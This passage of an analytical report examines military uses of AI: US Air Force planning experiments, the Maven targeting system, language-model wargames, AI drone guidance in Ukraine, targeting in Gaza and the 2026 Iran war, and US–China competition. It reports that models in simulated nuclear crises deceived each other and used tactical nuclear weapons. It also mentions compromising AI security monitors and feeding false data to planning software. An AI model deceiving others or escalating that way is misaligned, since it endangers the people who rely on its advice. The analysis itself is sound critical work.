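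Finding an army doesn't reveal what it will do, either. The Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* observes that the Romans could see nearly all of Hannibal's troops at Cannae and still suffered a catastrophic defeat. Hannibal had arranged his army so that they would misread his plan. AI that predicts an enemy's behaviour from past patterns might be fooled the same way, particularly if the enemy has a copy of the AI and can practise against it.

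### Command and cyber defence

Burdette and colleagues expect militaries that use AI to adopt something close to "mission command", in which senior leaders set the goals and local units decide how to achieve them. They doubt that a single machine will command an entire army or that swarms will be left to run themselves. Frontline units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, and better AI at both levels wouldn't remove that difference when the enemy is jamming the radios. The argument is sensible, but it is weaker where communications are fast and secure.

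The study gives a more optimistic view of cyber defence than many forecasts of AI dominance do. An attacker now needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, so if AI writes software with far fewer flaws, defenders benefit more than attackers do. But the AI tools also become targets, and an intruder who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network. The benefit would also come late for power grids and other systems that still run on old code.

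### AI tools against human planners

The US Air Force has compared AI with human staff in a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, six companies and an Air Force team built software to match weapons and aircraft to targets. Teams with the software then competed against teams without it.

Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that an algorithm took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). But not all of the options would have worked. He gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

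The U.S. Department of War says that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, with accuracy similar to the humans'. In one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and if a person had to check every answer to find them, much of the benefit of speed would be lost.

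DASH-3, that September, gave AI tools a harder job. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise courses of action, meaning sequences of moves that would achieve a commander's aim. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the official results:

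| | Time to produce courses of action | Share that were viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool |

The gap is large, and the organisers saw no hallucinations (made-up or irrelevant answers). But the comparison favours the AI because it sets the best tool's 97 per cent against a typical human score of 48 per cent. The winning company had also cleaned up all the spreadsheets and translated the written briefings for its software beforehand, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026).

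The humans had about 20 pages to read and an hour to solve problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside their normal training. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use an unclassified imitation of their usual systems. Ohlund noted that the computer, for its part, does not forget. Still, war often presents people with unfamiliar problems when they are tired and in a hurry, so this was a reasonable way to test them.

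Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take a little over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of the time. AI for the other 12 steps could save much more, and the Air Force hopes to build it. None of the six companies' tools was ready for real operations at the time.

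The Air Force has continued the tests. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a later experiment, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another round in September. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), the Pentagon had already launched Agent Network in June to turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, with humans still selecting the targets.

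Richards and Arrington think AI could allow smaller headquarters that are easier to hide, but they warn that a small staff may not cope when it loses its network or a key officer. A real headquarters also faces an enemy who adapts, and the DASH problems did not include one. An opponent who knew how the software ranked its options could prepare for the top one, or feed the software false fuel figures. A plan that experts rate as "viable" might then be the one the enemy wanted. Human planners are open to the same problem, and the experiment doesn't show whether they or the software would suffer more from it.

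The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises test the steps from finding a target in satellite images to striking it. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps have used them to develop the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that has since been used in war. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 CSET case study by Emelia Probasco, reports that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

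A hundredfold cut in staff would be valuable even if the strikes were no better. But the comparison is between an exercise and a real invasion 20 years earlier, and computers and communications improved a lot in between. It also measures how many targets a cell can process, not whether it chooses the ones that would make an enemy give up. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that NATO tested its own version of Maven in exercises and declared it fully operational in August 2026.

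### Language models in wargames

Unlike planning tests, wargames can include a thinking opponent. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which examines how leading models handle escalation and arms control, cites one of the few comparisons of models with human experts, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). In that study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave language models the same decisions.

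The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but they were sometimes more aggressive and varied with the model and the instructions. When a model simulated a discussion among the players, the players were implausibly polite to one another. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

This is a good reason not to use those models as stand-ins for human leaders. It is weaker evidence on whether AI gives good strategic advice, because the experts' choices weren't necessarily right. The models also came from 2024 or earlier. They never played against the experts, who therefore had no chance to find and exploit the models' habits.

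In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned about what their opponents believed, and none chose to surrender.

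The outcome of many of the games depended on "escalation dominance", an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. A side has it when it can credibly threaten to go one step further than its opponent will. In one game Claude, playing a declining great power, de-escalated because its rival would accept more risk. In another it had the stronger nuclear arsenal and launched an expanded nuclear campaign to avoid looking weak. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end, and kept losing as a result, but it escalated much further when there was a deadline.

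Payne sees this as support for Kahn's theory, since the side more willing to escalate gained leverage as long as events stayed under control. The result also resembles Fearon's auction, in which the bidder who accepts more risk wins. But the models had almost certainly been trained on Kahn's ideas and decades of commentary on them, so when they act as he predicted, their behavior may reflect that training rather than the truth of his theory.

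Unlike the DASH problems, Payne's games have opponents that adapt, but a model that orders a nuclear strike has no city or family at risk. A human leader who is losing may back down where all three models fought on. Twenty-one games are also too few to show much about how each model behaves in each type of crisis. The results are more useful as a warning to anyone considering giving such a model authority over weapons. An AI adviser that plans air strikes very well could still push a government into a war it would have been better off avoiding.

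## What have recent wars shown?

In war, unlike in most exercises, the enemy changes tactics and leaders suffer for their mistakes. Armed forces have used AI in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, and the same questions apply to each war: what the AI did, whether it made operations faster, cheaper or more accurate, whether the enemy adapted, and whether the side with better AI achieved its aims.

### Ukraine: the last few hundred metres

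Many of Ukraine's small attack drones use AI for terminal guidance, which means steering the drone during the final part of its attack. The pilot marks a vehicle on the drone's video feed while the radio link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the vehicle and steers towards it, even if jamming, trees or hills cut the link.

The defence researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, an attacker would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. If, for illustration, a drone costs $500 and the guidance adds $100, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $800.

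The gain may be smaller for good crews. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, two British researchers who study the war, wrote in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 20 to 40 per cent were already getting through, a rise to 75 per cent would multiply the success rate by roughly two to four, not five.

Software can also follow a target much more easily than it can find one. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. People therefore still do much of the searching.

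Both sides adapted quickly. Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and can't be jammed, and Ukraine copied them. The cable solves much the same problem as terminal guidance without any AI, but it adds weight and limits the drone's range. Russia also developed its own AI drones, including the V2U, which Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 could search for targets by itself using an American Nvidia chip. Soldiers on both sides hung nets over roads and welded cages onto vehicles. According to the Modern War Institute, drones and the defences against them have changed within weeks or months in Ukraine, much faster than armies normally buy equipment.

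AI guidance looks close to necessary in the Ukraine war, but it hasn't been decisive. Drones have helped Ukraine's outnumbered army slow the Russian advance, and either side would be in serious trouble without them. But at the end of 2025 Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine, only slightly more than three years earlier. Even if Ukraine had kept a fivefold advantage in hit rates to itself, Russia could have offset it with 2.2 times as many drones under Lanchester's square law.

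### Gaza: more targets than anyone could check

Israel used AI mainly to produce targets. A system called the Gospel recommended buildings and other sites to bomb, and another called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said that they used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. With the new system, they produced 100 a day during the short war of May 2021, more than 700 times the earlier rate. The pace of strikes grew much less. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that Israel had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its war with Hamas, against 5,000 to 6,000 during the 51-day war of 2014. The daily rate roughly quadrupled, from about 110 to about 430.

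Even this fourfold increase wasn't all due to AI. Israel had far larger aims after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 than in 2014, and was willing to use much more force. But the difference between the two increases suggests that once software can produce targets almost without limit, the number of strikes depends on aircraft, bombs and what commanders will permit.

Lavender's error rate is in dispute. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was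 a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the software was a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently.

Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records. The 90 per cent figure also depends on who counts as a militant, and Abraham's sources said the system sometimes flagged police and rescue workers whose communications resembled those of Hamas members.

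People set the rule that may have mattered most for civilians. Abraham's sources said that early in the war, the army allowed strikes to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. On those figures, 100 strikes on junior militants would have targeted the wrong person about 10 times, while the rule would have permitted up to 2,000 civilian deaths. The military said it assessed each strike individually. This is a grim example of Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about judgment. When prediction takes little effort, a decision about how many deaths are acceptable applies to thousands of strikes instead of dozens.

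Hamas had spent years digging tunnels, so it already had a defence against aerial surveillance. Israel wanted to destroy Hamas as a military and governing force and to bring home the hostages. Two years of war killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and tens of thousands of Palestinians, but Hamas still had armed men and controlled part of Gaza when a ceasefire began in October 2025. Most of the hostages who came home alive were freed in negotiated exchanges.

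### Iran: how Maven turned data into target lists

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Commentators quickly compared the American use of AI with Israel's in Gaza, but RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that the Pentagon had been building AI into its targeting for nearly a decade. Project Maven began in 2017 to try to sort through drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built. Anthropic's Claude was added to the system in late 2024.

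CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explain how the system works. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Maven collects satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data, and displays them on one map. The American command for the Middle East was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024.
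2. Computer-vision models look for vehicles, buildings and equipment in the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or correct the labels.
3. An officer asks for a type of target, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and the system lists what it has and ranks the entries by importance.
4. Software suggests which aircraft or missile to use, after comparing distance, fuel and time to strike.
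5. A human chooses an option and orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Reports of the damage come in, and the system uses them to draw up a new list within minutes.

Claude is a language model, so it plays a different role from the computer-vision models that find objects in images. Officers can question it in ordinary language, and such a model can look for patterns in thousands of detections over time, help interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest courses of action. According to The Jerusalem Post, which retells a report in the American press, Claude suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates while the US military was planning the attack. The military used it despite a bitter contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic at the time.

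The time savings could be very large. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, each analyst could do about 33 times as much analysis. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Together, those would be a fiftyfold gain, but nobody has published a test that would confirm it.

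There is much less evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, show that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since tests in 2023 and 2024, so these numbers may be badly out of date. But when Al-Monitor (2026) covered the system's role in Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how it had performed.

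### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. By 8 April, after 38 days, the White House put the total at more than 13,000, including over 2,000 command posts and related sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

| Period | Targets struck per day |
|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
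| After three weeks | 300 to 500 |
| Average over the first 38 days | About 340 |

The pace fell by more than half although the software stayed the same. One likely reason is that planners had prepared much of the first day's target list in advance. The United States had spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with enough aircraft and missiles to hit many targets at once. Maven probably helped prepare the list and keep the later strikes going, but the first-day total partly reflects how many weapons were within range and how long planners had to get ready.

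The strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials, and wrecked much of the country's conventional military. Iran could not protect its airspace. But the number of targets doesn't show whether they were the right ones, and one of the first strikes hit a primary school.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 150 to at least 175, and most of the dead were children. The building had once belonged to a military base.

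A preliminary American investigation found that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that Central Command had used coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. American intelligence maps still didn't show that the site had become a school, and The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying it as one. In July, three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence. The warnings even appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

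Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, but by mid-July the Pentagon had not released their findings (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The public account therefore relies heavily on leaks from people who may want to protect a commander or a piece of software.

Most of those sources blame people for the error. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and former military officials said much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The US military also made terrible mistakes before it had Claude. Lawfare cites American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021.

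The AI-assisted process may still be partly at fault. According to Klare's account of the preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI didn't create the bad data, it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make decisions. A faster system lets people act on more outdated records. Officers may also trust a list too readily because a computer produced it, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

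The speed of the campaign is a poor excuse, however. If a thorough check of one target takes an analyst an hour, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, and the military had been preparing for longer than that. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the Pentagon had also cut back the office that Congress created to prevent such accidents. AI might have caught the mistake by comparing each target with a public map and flagging any that looked like a school. Some targeting experts now want the Pentagon to do this.

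An earlier American strike shows a different kind of failure, in which the software correctly detected a vehicle but did not identify the people in it. During the 2019 raid that killed the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim.

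Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. In the two years before, the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, so recorded deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had made part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the standard for strikes there. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can separate the effect of Maven from the effect of the looser standard. The figures are a good reason to doubt that AI has made American strikes safer, but they don't show that it has made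 them more dangerous.

### Iran's answer

Iran had no hope of winning in the air, so it fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. The Modern War Institute cites reports that Iranian strikes affected facilities linked to Amazon's cloud-computing business in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Iran had also spread authority among local commanders, which made it easier to keep fighting after its leaders died.

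Iran's most effective response was to threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Within a day of the first attacks, traffic through the strait was 81 per cent lower than on 22 February. Only four crude oil tankers passed on 1 March, compared with an average of 24 a day in January. By 12 March, tanker traffic was about 92 per cent below its level in the week before the war.

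Iran could force the closure without defeating the US Navy, as long as it had enough mines, missiles and drones to convince shipowners, crews and insurers that the voyage was too dangerous. Faster targeting can help destroy missile launchers, but it can't assure insurers that none are left. The closure caused a global fuel crisis and put political pressure on the United States and its allies, which Iran could not have done by shooting down American aircraft.

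A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. Talks then failed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. The United States began a second blockade six days later.

### Running short of missiles

The war used up munitions much faster than factories could replace them. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates that the United States used about half of its initial stock of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down missiles, and of the new ground-launched Precision Strike Missile. The country also used about a third of its stock of several other munitions, including the Tomahawk cruise missile.

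Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore* reports that American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the war. The Pentagon had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, so this was nearly twelve years' worth of purchases. Restoring the stock could take until 2030 or 2031, and THAAD supplies may not recover until the second half of 2029.

These shortages limited what the United States could do next. By July it had fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 THAAD interceptors, according to Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Trump reportedly called off a major attack on Iran that month because of the lack of interceptors (Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026)). CSIS thinks the United States still had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, but it would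 also need them in a war with China. In November, government auditors found that the Pentagon had no "overarching plan" to monitor and rebuild its stocks, according to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon lacks unified plan to rebuild stockpiles drained by Iran war* (2026).

This is what the long-war argument predicts. AI helped the United States choose targets faster, but it didn't increase the supply of missiles. Faster targeting probably empties missile stocks sooner, if it affects them at all. A system that found Iran's launchers before they fired would have saved some interceptors, though. Yet after the main American campaign, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to Fox News.

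That also matters for the argument about nuclear deterrence. Iran had lost control of its airspace, and the United States had more than five weeks of heavy bombing to find its weapons. An attacker trying to disarm Russia or China would have about half an hour and would need to find almost every nuclear weapon. The comparison is rough, because American forces weren't trying to destroy every Iranian missile at once, but it gives little support to the idea that today's AI can find all of a large country's hidden weapons.

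### The position in late 2026

By late November the two sides were still exchanging strikes, at a lower intensity than in the spring, and talks had stalled (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). In early December, Iran stepped up its attacks on ships in the strait and disabled some. American aircraft were still attacking air-defence and cruise-missile sites along the coast, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

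Neither side has got what it wanted. On 4 December, Iran's top security official said its seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The US military said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels out through the strait in recent months, so Iran no longer had the near-total hold on shipping it had in March. The American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 ships, and Trump argued that it was choking Iran's economy.

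The American government had given several reasons for the war with Iran, including regime change and stopping the country from getting a nuclear weapon. The Islamic Republic survived, with Khamenei's son as its new leader, and the nuclear dispute remained unsettled. The Pentagon put the military cost at $48.3 billion by November. The Republicans lost control of Congress that month, and many observers thought the war was part of the reason. Iran is weaker and poorer than it was in February, so the outcome looks more like a stalemate than an Iranian victory.

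### Did AI win the opening phase?

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, thinks people will remember the war as the first big combat operation that was "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI (*The First AI-Driven War?*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). His company sells Maven, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is modest enough to be plausible. Going from eight or nine separate systems to one would make any large operation more productive.

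A stronger version of this view, that AI won the opening phase, is harder to defend because the United States would almost certainly have won it anyway. In 1991 and 2003, American-led forces quickly gained control of Iraq's skies without anything like Maven. Iran in 2026 had weak air defences and faced two of the world's best air forces. If AI let those air forces do in a day what would otherwise have taken a week, it saved time and perhaps some pilots' lives. It may also have let them hit more leaders and launchers before they moved. But it didn't change who won control of the air, so it wasn't decisive even in the opening phase.

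The opposing view is that AI improved military operations but did not change strategy. The Modern War Institute comes close to this view when it concludes that airpower can "dominate the target deck and still leave the strategic system contested". Events since March fit this view well. The American government could not use Maven to find out which political settlement Iran would accept, or whether it was worth starting a war to get one.

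Still, operations and strategy are not entirely separate. Iran's hold over the strait depended on weapons that American forces had failed to find and destroy. If AI had located every coastal launcher and mine-laying drone in the first week, shipowners might have sent their tankers back, and Iran would have lost most of its bargaining power. So the stalemate is partly a failure of targeting. It is strong evidence that the AI of early 2026 is not decisive in a war like this, but weaker evidence that much better AI would not be.

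AI may also have made strategy worse. A government that expects to hit 1,000 targets on the first day may believe it can win quickly and easily, and so be more willing to attack. There is no good evidence that this belief persuaded Trump, who also had Israeli intelligence and lobbying to consider. But the bombing of the school in Minab shows that faster strikes can cause political damage, because allies and voters will want to know how a school got onto the target list. Months later, the American government still had not publicly explained this.

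The biggest problem with all these judgments is that nobody has seen the same war without AI. Without Maven, the United States might have struck 900 targets on the first day, or 100, and the outcome in the strait might have been the same either way. The two sides were also so unequal that a large American advantage in the air shows little about how a war with China would go, and Israel's war in Gaza was even more one-sided.

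Ukraine provides a better comparison because both armies are large, and drones with and without AI guidance have attacked similar targets on the same front. Even there, crews may save the AI-guided drones for the most important targets or the most heavily jammed areas, which would distort the hit rates. The comparison also covers single drone attacks rather than whole battles. If AI guidance makes each attack five times as likely to succeed, an army that is the only one to have it should win more fights, but Russia and Ukraine both adopted it before anyone could measure how many more.

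## Can the United States or China hold a lead long enough to use it?

Russia and Ukraine copied each other's drones within months, so neither had much time to exploit an advantage. Whether the United States or China could hold a lead longer depends on the kind of lead. Being ahead in AI can mean having the best model, the most computing power, the armed forces that use AI most, or the factories and shipyards to build what AI would control.

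| Lead | United States | China | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Has made every frontier model since 2023 | Seven months behind on average | United States, by months |
| Computing power | 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 | About 10% | United States, by about seven to one |
| Military adoption | Heavy use in the 2026 war with Iran | Prototypes and experiments, but no major war since 1979 | Probably the United States, but nobody has a common measure |
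| Shipbuilding capacity (2023) | Under 100,000 gross tons a year | About 23 million gross tons a year | China, by more than 200 to one |

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The seven-month average comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found similar gaps. In April, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

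In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the part of a website or app that people see. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the best American models turned about 20 into attacks that let the attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 managed none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

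Both results can be right, because a model can be excellent at web design and mediocre at hacking. The hacking result matters more for military power. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could already threaten a small, badly defended network. The cyber gap had also been shrinking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the British testers' estimate that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

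Other measures make the gap look tiny. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it has "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) reports the underlying figure, an American lead of 2.7 per cent in March. CAISI's results suggest one reason for the disagreement. On a public set of high-school competition maths problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 per cent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42 and 80 per cent. A test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't show which is ahead, and developers can train their models for public tests. But outsiders can't check a private test, and CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the two competitors.

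### Chips, ships and drones

The shares of computing power come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs and production data to work out where chips ended up. Counting by owner instead, Epoch AI gives Chinese companies just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. (They also rent chips abroad, so they can use more than they own.)

China can't easily make up the difference with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022, while Nvidia's would have that of 23 million.

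The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to avoid delays. China is increasing production, but Nvidia is getting more computing from each gigabyte. By 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these would make Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's, if Huawei relies on Chinese memory alone.

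RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that America's advantage in chips would matter more than who had the best model. It predicted that China would match American models that year, which didn't happen on Epoch's index. But the argument doesn't depend on the models being equal for long. If they were equal, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies as China, provided it didn't use the extra chips to serve customers.

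China leads in heavy industry. The shipbuilding figures are a US Navy intelligence estimate. They exaggerate China's advantage in warships because most of the Chinese capacity builds merchant ships, but they are a better guide to which country could replace its losses in a long war. CSIS wrote in 2024 that China was acquiring advanced weapons five to six times as fast as the United States. Chinese companies also make most of the world's small commercial drones, and both Russia and Ukraine have depended on Chinese parts. The American missile shortage after the war with Iran makes the comparison worse for the United States.

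A new shipyard takes years to build and needs thousands of trained workers. China's industrial lead will therefore probably outlast any lead the United States gets from its current AI models, unless AI transforms construction.

### "Six to twelve months ahead" in defence

A spring 2026 Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, reports that some US officials believed the country was "probably 6-12 months ahead" of China in using AI for national defence. This is the closest thing to a public estimate of the lead in military adoption, but it is weakly supported because the column does not name the officials or give a measure or method.

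The officials also had a reason to make the lead sound valuable and fragile. They credited much of it to Anthropic, and they wanted the government to keep using the company's models during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Their figure also matched the usual estimate at the time of how far behind China's *models* were, so they may have assumed that a better model meant a better-equipped military.

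A proper estimate of the lead would compare when each side could first do the same job equally well. The American targeting exercises with Maven would be a good basis for comparison, if anyone knew when a Chinese headquarters first matched their results. Outsiders do know that American forces have used AI in a major war and Chinese forces have not. That favours the United States, but it can't be converted into a lead in months.

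Using AI in one war also doesn't mean that a military has adopted it thoroughly. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pentagon's progress "uneven" and describes a scenario in which the United States loses a war over Taiwan in 2027, partly because it adapted too slowly. Lyons and Ryseff's think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), is chaired by Eric Schmidt and exists to strengthen American competitiveness.

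### China's plans for "intelligentised" warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, "informatisation" (connecting forces through computer networks) and "intelligentisation" (building AI into those forces). Lyons and colleagues say that China aims to integrate all three by 2027.

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by the Japanese colonel Koichiro Takagi, examines what the PLA expects from AI. Takagi read about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper published in 2023, of which 132 discussed intelligentisation. Military decision-making came up most often, in 40 articles, followed by uncrewed weapons in 27. Another 14 covered "cognitive" operations, such as using personal data to aim disinformation at the people most likely to believe it.

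Some authors expected AI to take over command in three phases:

1. A commander asks a language model about similar battles in history.
2. The model writes the reconnaissance plan, the firing plan and eventually the whole operational plan.
3. AI runs everything from planning to combat, and perhaps only another AI can beat it.

The last phase relies on the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself and beat a predecessor that had learned from human games. But war, unlike Go, has no fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly.

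Chinese authors raised similar doubts. They wrote that battlefield data are unlabeled and full of deception, and that a language model gives unreliable answers on military subjects missing from its training. Some concluded that humans would always decide who wins. Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the complaint about unreliable answers applies much less now, but an enemy can still use decoys.

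The PLA is pressing ahead anyway because, according to Takagi, its writers think that first-class armies design new kinds of war and second-class armies respond to them. They also expect a new kind of war to make old problems irrelevant, just as cars ended London's problem with horse manure. Takagi is sceptical and compares them to Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist who predicted in the 1920s that bombing alone would win wars. Douhet was wrong, but by 1945 every great power needed aircraft. Similarly, the PLA could be right to invest in AI even if its writers are as wrong about AI as Douhet was about bombing.

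Much less is public about what Chinese units have. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. Reuters reported the following month that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle, powered by DeepSeek's AI, that could support troops autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese company on another system that uses DeepSeek. These examples show that the PLA has equipment and is experimenting with it, but they show little about how it would perform against an enemy that jams and deceives it.

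### How a model lead shrinks

Some of China's catching up is ordinary science, since anyone can read published papers and Chinese researchers have made advances of their own. Chinese companies also publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of most of their models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how this speeds up adoption, which in turn brings improvements. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

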